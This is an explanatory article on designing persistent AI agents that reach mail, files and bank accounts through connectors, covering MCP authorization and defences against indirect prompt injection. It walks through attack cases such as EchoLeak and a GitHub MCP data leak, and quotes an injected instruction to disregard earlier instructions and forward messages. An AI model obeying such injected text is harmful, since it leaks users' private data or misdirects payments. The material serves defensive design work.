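# Safety design of persistent AI agents connected to external services

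## What a persistent agent with connectors is

A persistent AI agent is a program built around a large language model that keeps information between sessions and can start work without a new request from its user. Vendors usually call it an "always-on agent". It works mainly in services the user already has, such as a mailbox, calendar, code host or payment account. It reaches each service through a connector, which is software that lets the agent read from or act in an outside service. Some vendors call connectors "apps" or "plugins". Shivam's October 2026 Business Standard article, *Chatbots to always-on AI*, lists OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark as consumer products of this kind. Their designers have to decide what an agent may do in a user's accounts while the user isn't watching, and how anyone will find out when it does something wrong.

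### The model and its tools

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put a second program around the model and give that program a set of tools. Each tool is a named operation with defined inputs, such as searching the mailbox for a word, opening a file or creating a calendar entry. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program carries out the operation and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the resulting loop, in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes the task or has to ask the user something.

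Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files expenses from photos of business trip receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it doesn't know the cap and stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Nobody scripted that step. The freedom to choose the next step separates an agent from older office automation, and it is also why nobody can list all of an agent's actions in advance.

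The same paper divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, such as a rule to flag any expense above a hundred dollars. The other two are the tools and the environment, which is the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach. Anthropic argues that safety depends on all four, since an attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. A firm that buys an agent cannot retrain the model, but it can usually decide which tools to connect and what the agent can reach.

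### What makes an agent persistent

The loop ends when the task ends, and the next session starts blank unless another part of the system preserves the results. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

*Always-On Agents*, a research survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines an always-on system as one that has an identity that survives restarts, owns lasting state that it can change, and uses that state in later action. The definition does not depend on how many hours a day the program runs. An agent that wakes once a day and acts on what it stored the day before qualifies. Running around the clock is not enough if the agent clears everything between requests.

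Their definition also includes an assistant that acts only when the user opens a session, as long as it remembers earlier sessions. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) uses a narrower definition, which also requires the agent to be proactive and act without direct supervision. Memory and proactivity bring different risks, because memory lets an old input influence a new action, while proactivity lets the agent act when the user is not present.

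A persistent agent's state is everything that survives between sessions and shapes its later behaviour: remembered facts, the files that set its identity and instructions, installed skills (reusable packages of instructions), schedules and credentials. Ding and colleagues point out that these records can affect more than anyone intended. A stored preference can silently fill in the details of a tool call, and a saved credential can open an account long after the user meant the access to end. For an agent that resets between sessions, a designer can mostly rely on checking the current request and tool calls. They argue that this check is not enough once state persists, because the stored state may already contain the fault when the request arrives.

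### One run, from event to saved state

"Always-on" describes the user's experience of the product. According to Anthropic, the agent is asleep most of the time, meaning the model is processing nothing. An event wakes the agent for a stretch of work called a run. The event opens a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls, and the loop does the task inside that session. The agent then saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. A background run is one that a timer or an outside event starts with no user watching.

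According to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who host agents on its network, the platform unloads an agent after roughly two minutes of idleness. The agent's schedules and anything it wrote to its database survive, but values in working memory and unanswered requests to other services are lost. If an agent starts a software test that takes twenty minutes, the reasoning that led to the test is gone by the time the result wakes the agent. The guide describes three ways to recover the context: feed the whole earlier conversation back to the model, read a short note that the agent wrote before it was unloaded, or look up the current step in a stored plan. Replaying the conversation is simplest but requires processing the entire history again. A note or a plan is shorter, but the agent then has only what an earlier run wrote down, including any mistakes.

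Around the loop Anthropic places five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

In Anthropic's design, every source of events writes to the event inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, and a background program picks up the events one at a time. If the sources called the agent directly, two events that arrived together might start competing runs, and a crash might lose an event. The inbox also tracks the status of each event and can discard duplicates. Cloudflare guards against duplicates too, which are common because an outside service may resend a notice if it gets no confirmation. A repeated event wastes only a little computing when an agent sorts mail, but it could cause an agent that pays bills to pay one twice.

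Timers create events at set times. Cloudflare's sample agent, a project manager, checks deadlines every morning at nine and updates its task list every half hour. An agent with timers can also schedule its own next run in the middle of a job. For example, if another service is still producing a video, Cloudflare's agent can set a timer to check again in a minute, then wait longer each time the video isn't ready.

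Memory carries information from one run to the next. It holds only what later runs are likely to need, such as the owner's preferences or a supplier's usual terms. Developers may also store the full record of a session. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents keeps this record as a durable log outside the model's context window (the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once), so that the harness can reread earlier events.

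Permissions set what the agent may do. Anthropic's own apps let users set each action to always allow, needs approval, or block. A user might let the agent read the calendar freely but require an approval prompt before it sends an invitation. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. If the agent is running in the background at night and no one can answer the prompt, it has to wait, skip the step, or proceed under a rule that the user or vendor set earlier.

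An agent uses the outbox to send finished work and questions to the user. For example, *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a program that runs agents in the background and brings each one back to the user only when it has finished or is stuck. The user does not have to watch a screen, but sees mostly what the agent reports, so an agent that wrongly treats a task as finished will report success.

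### Connectors, tokens and scopes

To connect a mailbox, the user chooses the mail service from a list, signs in on the service's own page and sees the permissions that the agent's vendor requests. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, a credential under the OAuth standard that lets software use the account without the password. The token's scopes define which operations it permits, so a token may let the software read mail but not send it. Composio's *Is it safe to connect Claude to Gmail?*, a vendor's blog post, explains that when an access token expires, the software uses a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, to get a new one without asking the user to log in again. A persistent agent depends on this step because its user may be away for days.

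Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an AI application (the client) call tools offered by a service (the server). An MCP server for email might offer one tool that searches messages and another that creates a draft. The model produces the tool's name and inputs, the client passes on the request, and the software behind the connector uses the access token to carry it out in the mailbox. The model doesn't need to see the token.

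An agent's access to a service is limited both by the tools its connector offers and by the operations its token allows, and users easily confuse the two. Composio notes that Claude's own Gmail connector can read mail and write drafts but cannot send, and that the scope it requests can still be broader than what the user sees it do. Someone who steals the token could use that extra access, and so could any tools the vendor adds later. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its present task needs, so both limits should be tight.

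The agent acts with the user's permissions and under the user's name. Anthropic warns in its help pages that when a person connects a service, Claude can read, and potentially change, whatever data that person's account permissions allow. Claude can also run scheduled tasks, which are saved jobs that run in the cloud without the user's computer. Anthropic says in its documentation that anything these tasks do through a connector appears under the user's name, so a colleague who receives a message from the agent sees it as a message from the user.

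Other people can also use connected content to manipulate an agent. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In Anthropic's example, someone sends the user an email instructing the agent to disregard its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Forwarding them would be exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it.

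### On-demand assistants and persistent agents

An assistant that works only on request can use the same connectors as a persistent agent. For example, Anthropic says that Claude reads data through its Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive connectors only when the user explicitly asks for something that requires it, and that it retrieves the minimum. A persistent agent differs from such an assistant in five ways.

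An on-demand assistant works only when its user starts it. A timer or an outside event can also start a persistent agent. Cloudflare lists inbound email among these events, and where email is a trigger, anyone who knows the address can start a run. These runs also carry less of the owner's authority, because the agent has only an instruction the owner wrote some time ago. Anthropic therefore says that the saved instruction for a scheduled task assigns the work but cannot count as approval or consent for actions during the run.

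During a conversation, the user can read along and interrupt, though not every user does. Nobody reads along during a background run. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that, for agents inside companies, "the limits have to be built into the system itself" because a team cannot count on a person to check each step. Claude Managed Agents also logs every tool call and its result, which helps whoever investigates afterwards.

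The two kinds of software differ more subtly in how long access lasts, because both may hold a token that remains valid after the conversation ends. xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant, tells users that Grok reads a connected Google account when they ask a question, and that disconnecting revokes access immediately. The connection is unused between questions. A persistent agent may use its connection at any hour until the user removes it, and its access can be broad by default. The form for creating one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes some, and the agent can use them to write as well as read.

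An on-demand session may leave behind only the chat itself. Anthropic, for example, stores the data its Google connectors retrieve with the chat, so deleting the chat also deletes the data. A persistent agent keeps what it has learned in memories, notes, schedules and files, which continue to affect its behavior after a user deletes a transcript.

A user who asks a question usually notices a bad answer within a minute, before acting on it. An error in a background run goes unnoticed until somebody opens the record or the consequences appear. A status display is a poor substitute for checking the record. Anthropic marks a scheduled run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent did not do the work. A blocked network request or a missing tool shows up only in the transcript.

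Products can combine the two patterns. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* describes a scheduled task that runs in the cloud, scans a mailbox every hour and prepares replies. The user must still review and send each reply.

### A supplier's email at night

For example, the owner of a joinery firm with eight employees might do the bookkeeping herself and give a persistent agent three connectors. The mail connector lets it read messages and write drafts. The file connector lets it save each invoice in a folder and maintain a list of suppliers with their bank account numbers. The bank connector lets it prepare payments by filling in the payee, account number and amount. The owner releases prepared payments on her phone, usually several at once over breakfast. Every new email wakes the agent, and a timer wakes it at six each morning to prepare the payments due that day.

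At 2:10 one night, an email arrives from the address of the firm's timber supplier. The sender writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number and asks for the invoice due that morning to be paid there. The supplier may really have changed banks, or a fraudster may have taken over its mailbox and written the email to deceive a human bookkeeper. The email may also contain instructions for the agent that the owner would not see. Its arrival has started the agent while the owner is asleep. The agent has working tokens for all three services and the old account number in its supplier list, and the payment run is almost four hours away.

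## 2023 to 2025: attacks through connected content, and designs that limit the damage

The supplier's email could carry instructions for the agent because a language model receives both its owner's request and the contents of her mailbox as text. Researchers described this weakness in 2023, when chatbots first gained connections to outside services, and by 2025 they had used it to extract private data from commercial products. Nobody could guarantee that a model would always ignore such instructions, so some designers began building agents that limit the damage when the model obeys them.

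### The first connected chatbots

In 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT gained plugins, which let it fetch documents and call outside services for the user. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and when used in the Edge browser's sidebar, the chatbot could read the page the user had open. Until then, people who wanted to manipulate a chatbot mostly typed their instructions into it themselves. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could now manipulate a chatbot remotely through content it read, and they named this indirect prompt injection.

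Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 applications. Instructions on a web page affected Bing's chatbot even when a human visitor couldn't see them. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack could work but not how often. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to use injected text to steal data, promote fraudulent sites and distort summaries, and they thought such text might copy itself from mailbox to mailbox. They also predicted that an assistant could read an email, look up personal data and send it away with no human involved.

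The software developer Simon Willison helped to coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can protect a database because its commands follow a fixed grammar and software can keep them separate from the data, but ordinary prose has no such separation. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model processes everything it reads as one sequence of tokens, or small units of text, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

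His list of affected products runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 and its plugins in May to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and includes Google Bard, Slack and Grok. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data leaked, but blocking a route does not make the model harder to fool.

### EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP case

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office programs. When an employee asks it something, Copilot searches the mail and files that the employee can open and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. That text can therefore include both a stranger's message and an internal report. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately warned Microsoft that an outsider could steal data this way, in an attack they called EchoLeak.

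Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the case. The attacker had no access to Copilot and only had to send the employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open. If the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions, and private data would leave the company as the answer appeared on the screen. The data could come from internal files and messages or, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, from the employee's earlier chats with Copilot. The researchers got past Microsoft's existing classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its browser rules about which sites an answer could load content from.

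Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST, the US standards institute. It also includes a June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which marks exploitation as "none".

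The reported changes include removing certain links and embedded images from outside content, and adding an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some settings. Reddy and Gujral accept that this option makes Copilot less useful, because some outside mail is relevant to a user's question. They also propose tagging outside text so that the model treats it as information rather than instructions, though the tag helps only if the model follows it.

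The GitHub case involved GitHub's official MCP server, a connector that users add to an agent of their choice. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. The connector lets an agent read the repositories that the user can open, and propose changes to them. Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed how a stranger could use it to reach private material. Its researchers set up a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and, according to the copy of their post in the AI Incident Database, several private ones with sensitive information about the user. Outsiders can file bug reports or requests, called issues, on a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent.

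When the user asked the agent to deal with the open issues, it read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that anyone could read the pull request, although the private information did not enter the project's published files. Cyber Security News lists the user's address, salary and details of private repositories among the leaked data. All of this happened in a demonstration and harmed no real customer.

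DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the Invariant researchers found no flaw in GitHub's server code. The agent's tools worked as intended, and the harm came from their combination. The researchers said a developer who checks every action can avoid the leak, but they suspected that many users choose "always allow". DevClass saw no obvious fix. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented access to the private ones, but a developer who wanted help with both would then need separate sessions.

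Microsoft could fix Copilot centrally because it ran the whole product. In the GitHub case, the user had chosen the agent, the connector and how much access to grant. Willison argues that vendors cannot protect people who combine tools themselves.

### Three conditions for data theft

Both attacks depended on the same three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The agent could read private data, took in content that an attacker could write, and could send data out. If any one condition is missing, this kind of theft fails. The joinery firm's agent from the earlier example meets all three.

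| Condition | EchoLeak | GitHub MCP case | The joinery firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The employee's mail, files and earlier chats | The user's private repositories | The mailbox, invoices and supplier list |
| Untrusted content | Email from outside the company | Issues on the public project | Every incoming email |
| A way out | Content that loads when the answer appears | A public pull request | Drafts that the owner opens or sends |

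The firm's agent can write drafts but cannot send them. A draft could still leak data if the owner's mail program loads pictures automatically, because the program downloads the pictures when someone opens the message, and the download request can carry data with it. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection on his weblog, describes a similar case from May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could put messages in the user's own inbox without approval, and data could leak when the user opened one.

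The private data and the incoming mail have to stay, because the agent's job is to handle both. Willison considers the third condition, a way to send data out, the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful, and vendors have concentrated on it.

### Checking the links an agent opens

When an agent opens a link, the site receives the full web address. If an attacker gets the model to write private data into the address, the site's records will contain that data. The user may not notice, since agents often load images and link previews in the background. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how ChatGPT checks for this.

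OpenAI found that a list of trusted sites is not a sufficient defence. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and finish at an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Lists can also go out of date. Willison reports that researchers found in 2025 that Salesforce's list for its AI agent still included an expired domain. They registered the domain and received data about sales leads there. Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

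OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public web pages before the agent loads it automatically. A separate crawler, a program that collects pages as a search engine does, builds the index without access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent may load an address that is in the index, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to load it.

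The check covers only leaks through the address itself. A page at an approved address may still contain false information or injected instructions. OpenAI describes the check as one of several layers of defense.

Anthropic applied a similar rule to Claude's web-fetching tool. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found an exception that let Claude also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it has since removed the exception.

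In June 2026, OpenAI began to offer Lockdown Mode, a stricter ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests that could carry sensitive data. It uses fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. Injected text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it removes some functions. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

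### When the harm is a payment

Link checks would not protect the joinery owner from the changed bank account, because a fraudster can redirect a payment without any private data leaving the firm. The fraudster needs the agent to act on text from a stranger, and here that text may contain only a false account number, with no hidden instructions.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in autumn 2025, covers this case because it counts the ability to make changes as well as the ability to communicate externally. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

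When the owner's agent handles the supplier's email, it has all three properties in a single run. She could split the work between a night run that reads mail but has no bank connector and a morning run, at six, that prepares payments without reading mail. The night run could still enter the new account number in the supplier list, and the morning run would use it. The rule limits each session, but a persistent agent carries information from one session to the next. To protect the payment, the firm would also have to control what the night run may write to the list.

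### Design patterns for agents that read untrusted text

Many filters for injected text failed once attackers adapted to them. Willison considers even a product advertised as catching 95% of attacks a failure, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model can be vulnerable and examine what the surrounding software can still guarantee. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects, and they describe six agent designs that enforce this at least in part.

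The action selector is the most restrictive design. The model translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the result. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text in the shop's data cannot influence the model, since the model doesn't read it. But developers must prepare every action, and the agent loses most of its ability to interpret what it finds.

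In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the list has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email because that text draws on the calendar.

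The map-reduce pattern suits a job like finding this month's invoices in a folder. A separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to "Is this an invoice?" Another step then collects the matching files and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker can write a file that is wrongly included, which they could also do by submitting a fake invoice, but that file cannot affect how the agent treats the others.

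Willison's dual-model pattern from 2023 generalises this. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the privileged model needs an email address from a message, the quarantined model finds it and ordinary software stores it under a variable name. The privileged model uses that name in its request to send an email, and the software fills in the real address when it makes the call. The address could be wrong, but the privileged model never sees any text from the message.

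The code-then-execute pattern takes the separation further by having the model write a complete program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to quarantined models. The remaining pattern, context minimisation, protects against hostile users instead of hostile documents. For example, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's request into a database search and then delete the request before writing the answer, so that a demand for a large discount in the request cannot influence the quote.

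Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several of these ideas to an email and calendar assistant. Asking the user to confirm each consequential action would stop many attacks if the user stayed vigilant, but even a careful user might miss data encoded in invisible characters. They also warn against skipping confirmation for messages to the user's colleagues, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. Planning in advance protects the choice and order of actions, but not their details. With two models, the attacker may still influence a reply that the quarantined model writes, and the privileged model passes it on without seeing it.

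At the joinery firm, these designs would stop the supplier's email from making the agent forward the mailbox. They would do less about the account number, because a plan leaves details like that to be filled in later.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with CaMeL, a system that uses the code-then-execute pattern and tracks the origin of every piece of data. Suppose the owner asks the agent to prepare payments for the invoices due today.

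A model that receives only her request writes a short program in a modified version of Python. The program finds the invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each, and calls the bank connector. The model has read no email when it writes the program, so no email can add a step to it.

A special interpreter then runs the program. When the program needs information from an invoice or a message, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model without tools, which returns the requested values. The interpreter labels each value with its source, and anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label. If the program adds together three amounts that came from emails, the total is also labelled as coming from email. Computer scientists call this technique information flow control.

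Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a policy that a developer wrote beforehand. For this firm, the policy might allow the bank connector to receive account numbers only from the supplier list. The number in the 2:10 email has the wrong label, so the interpreter blocks the payment. It would do so even if the quarantined model treated the fraudster's email as genuine.

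The owner's policy also has to block the agent from writing account numbers from email into the supplier list. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) observe in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that CaMeL follows labels only within a single program. If the night run saves the new account number in the list and the morning run starts a new program, the number has the list's label and looks trustworthy. Injected text can survive in an agent's memory the same way.

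CaMeL's protection prevents it from completing some tasks. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in an email. If Bob's email links to a shared document with the booking details, a program written before anyone read the email has no permission to open that document. The program may also assume that the only recent message from a "Bob" came from the Bob the user meant.

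Stanley and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 test tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an agent with no defence. The comparison is imperfect because CaMeL ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, while the other systems used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with which CaMeL did much worse. A second benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that often require unexpected steps. AgentDyn's developers report that CaMeL completed none of them. Stanley and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL's single program, which cannot adapt once it is running.

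### Enforcing the user's permissions outside the model

Stanley and colleagues built GAAP, a system that keeps the labels but lets the agent revise its plan. GAAP runs around the agent and controls which private data can go to which outside party. They assumed that an attacker may control the model completely, so the protection cannot depend on the model's conclusions.

Each permission pairs a piece of data with a recipient, such as the user's date of birth with a particular airline, and is marked allow or deny. To check in for a flight, the agent writes a plan in a small language of tool calls and conditions. An interpreter runs the plan, looks up the date of birth in a private store and labels it. The model doesn't see the date unless the user permits it. Before the plan sends the date to the airline, GAAP checks the saved permissions. If none applies, it pauses the agent and asks the user,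 then saves the answer for next time.

GAAP also keeps a permanent log of what it has disclosed. For example, the user may later ask the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number the user gave at check-in, so GAAP uses the log to label it accordingly and ask about the number. A persistent agent needs such a record because the two requests may be weeks apart. The labels can be precise only if someone has described what each tool sends and returns. Otherwise, GAAP assumes that a service may return everything it has ever received.

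The team tested seven kinds of disclosure attack across 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every one. Two alternatives each let five of the seven succeed on some tasks. One used a second model to judge each tool call. The other, Conseca, used an isolated model to write rules for the task from trusted information only. The team built the test around GAAP's own assumptions and did not include CaMeL, so the perfect score needs independent confirmation.

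GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the undefended agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. For those two benchmarks, the researchers assumed the user approved every disclosure, so the figures measure how much GAAP's planning reduces performance and exclude failures caused by a user refusing permission or not answering.

Some of the failures came from instructions the agent had written too early. In one task, the plan called for the most recent email about resetting a password. The quarantined model picked a message from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used it without checking it. In another, a shop required a one-time code and a second attempt at payment, but the plan had ruled out a second attempt.

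The protection also takes time and money. Tasks on the two public benchmarks took an average of 188 seconds with GAAP and 28 seconds without it, and model charges for running both benchmarks rose from $28.25 to $80.78. Over a series of 100 tasks, users answered an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when GAAP didn't save their answers. Eighty of those tasks were variations on the other twenty, so saved answers may have applied more often than they would in ordinary use. When an agent works at night, one unanswered question can delay a job until morning.

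GAAP protects the confidentiality of data but does not try to stop other kinds of manipulation. At the joinery firm, it might ask the owner whether the contents of the supplier's email may be sent to her bank. If she had already said yes, GAAP would let the fraudulent account number be sent. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with systems like CaMeL, which restrict the actions that untrusted data can influence.

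### Can a strict design handle open-ended work?

People want agents partly because nobody has to specify the steps in advance, but these designs work by specifying the steps or limiting who may influence them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so they designed their patterns to stop agents from attempting arbitrary tasks. CaMeL's result on AgentDyn suggests that such restrictions can make agents much less useful when the work is unpredictable.

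Much everyday work is more predictable than that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. Someone who asks an assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday doesn't want an incoming message to add another task. The plan only has to leave open the list of recipients, which the assistant doesn't know yet.

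GAAP allows some adaptation within a strict design. When a plan reaches a decision that couldn't be made in advance, it can pass selected results to the model, which writes a new plan. The labels on those results then apply to every call in the new plan, so the limits on disclosure stay in place. This replanning is the main reason GAAP gives up far fewer tasks than CaMeL, but it also accounts for much of GAAP's overhead.

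Geambasu and colleagues propose doing the planning earlier, before a user makes a request. They compare an agent that invents a procedure within seconds to a programmer who releases an untested prototype. Their proposed AI Workflow Store would hold procedures that teams of software agents, with human reviewers where needed, had already designed, attacked and tested. When a user made a request, the local agent would look for a matching workflow and fill in the particulars. The development effort is justified because many people need the same tasks done, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill.

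For the Airbnb request, a careful design might instead have a model check each incoming email for accommodation recommendations and show a booking button beside those that link to a trusted site. The user would decide whether to click it. An attacker who fooled the model could make a button appear beside the wrong email, but could not make the agent search the mailbox or spend money.

The store cannot contain every workflow, so its designers consider what the agent should do when nothing matches. It could refuse or wait for a new workflow, which is safe but slow. It could chain several tested workflows together, though nobody would have tested the combination. Or it could improvise immediately while the store prepares a workflow for next time, but the current request would then get no more protection than an ordinary agent provides. The store would also attract attackers, who might try to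 get a workflow with a hidden flaw accepted. Geambasu and colleagues present their proposal without measurements, so its task completion cannot be compared with GAAP's.

The joinery firm's morning payments would suit a stored workflow because the steps are the same every day. The workflow's designers could require the owner to confirm any change to a supplier's account number by calling the supplier on the phone number she already has. After the 2:10 email, she would then have to call before releasing the payment. If she asks the agent why timber costs have risen this year, nobody can list the steps beforehand, and the agent may need to read widely. She can leave the bank connector out of that run.

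## March 2025 to 2026: how a connector gets, limits and loses access

Leaving the bank connector out of a run protects the joinery owner's money only if the agent's mail and file credentials don't also work at the bank. For connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the rules on this are in its authorization specification. The protocol's maintainers published the first version in March 2025 and revised it in June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Most of the rules cover how an agent gets a token and where the token works. Fewer cover how access ends, although a persistent agent can keep its access long after the owner has forgotten granting it.

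### From copied keys to a separate login server

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without rules for connector credentials. *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study from the security company Astrix, reports that almost all of the first sample servers relied on passwords or on access keys that never expired (Skverer, 2025). A user would copy such a key from an account's settings into a configuration file. Anyone who obtained a copy could use the account until someone cancelled the key.

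The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added OAuth in March 2025. If developers implement it correctly, OAuth gives a connector short-term credentials with a limited scope, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* by the security firm Trail of Bits (2025). The March rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also let an MCP server log users in and issue its own tokens, so a developer who wanted to publish a calendar tool could end up running a login system.

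In June 2025 the maintainers split the two jobs between separate servers. According to Parecki (2025), who worked on the change, a dedicated authorization server logs users in and issues tokens, and the MCP server only checks the tokens it receives.

The June 2025 changes to the Model Context Protocol also required an agent's client to name the server it wants a token for. Without that rule, a malicious connector could obtain a token that also worked at other services. The November 2025 version gave clients a new way to identify themselves and let them request permissions in stages.

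| Revision | Main change to authorization | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth, with PKCE for every client | Long-lived keys in configuration files |
| June 2025 | A separate authorization server, and tokens for one named server | Connector developers running their own logins, and tokens that worked in too many places |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents, and permissions in stages | Agents and login services with no earlier relationship, and excessive first requests |
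| July 2026 | A check on which authorization server sent an answer, and client credentials that work only with their issuer | Codes and credentials sent to the wrong authorization server |

Authorization is still optional in MCP, and the rules cover only servers that an agent reaches over the web. A local MCP server, which runs as a program on the user's computer, takes its credentials from that computer's settings instead.

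### Connecting a mailbox, step by step

Suppose the joinery owner is setting up her agent and wants it only to read her mail. The setup involves three pieces of software: the agent's client, the MCP server for the mailbox, and the authorization server where she signs in.

In the first stage, called discovery, the client contacts the MCP server without a token, and the server refuses the request. Its response should include the scope the client needs, here permission to read mail, and can include the address of a document describing the MCP server. That document lists the authorization servers that issue tokens for this connector. The client picks one and downloads a second document, which contains the address of the login page and the security features that authorization server supports.

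Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers, warns that a malicious MCP server can supply any address during discovery, including one inside the private network where the client runs. For an agent in a cloud data centre, that address could lead to an internal service that hands out the data centre's own credentials. The guide advises developers to block private addresses and to apply the same check to redirects.

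Next, the client has to identify itself. Alpic's *The July 2026 MCP release* says this is difficult because an AI assistant and a login provider start with no prior relationship. A client metadata document solves this with a web page that the agent's vendor controls. The client gives the page's address as its ID, and the authorization server downloads the page to get the application's name and the addresses to which it may send users after login. An impostor who copies the vendor's name still can't publish a page on the vendor's domain.

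The method is weaker for desktop applications because their return address is the user's own computer, where another program could pose as the client. The authorization server therefore has to show the user the return address and should add a warning.

Before the owner sees anything, the client also prepares for PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It generates a long random secret and computes a hash of it, from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. It then opens her browser at the login page and sends the hash, the scope and the name of the MCP server.

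She signs in on the authorization server's page, so her password never reaches the agent. The page shows which application is requesting permission to read her mail. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a short code.

To exchange this code for a token, the client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash it received earlier. Someone who intercepted the code on its way through the browser wouldn't have the secret, so they couldn't redeem the code. PKCE proves that the party redeeming the code is the one that asked for it, but not that this party is honest. A client must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

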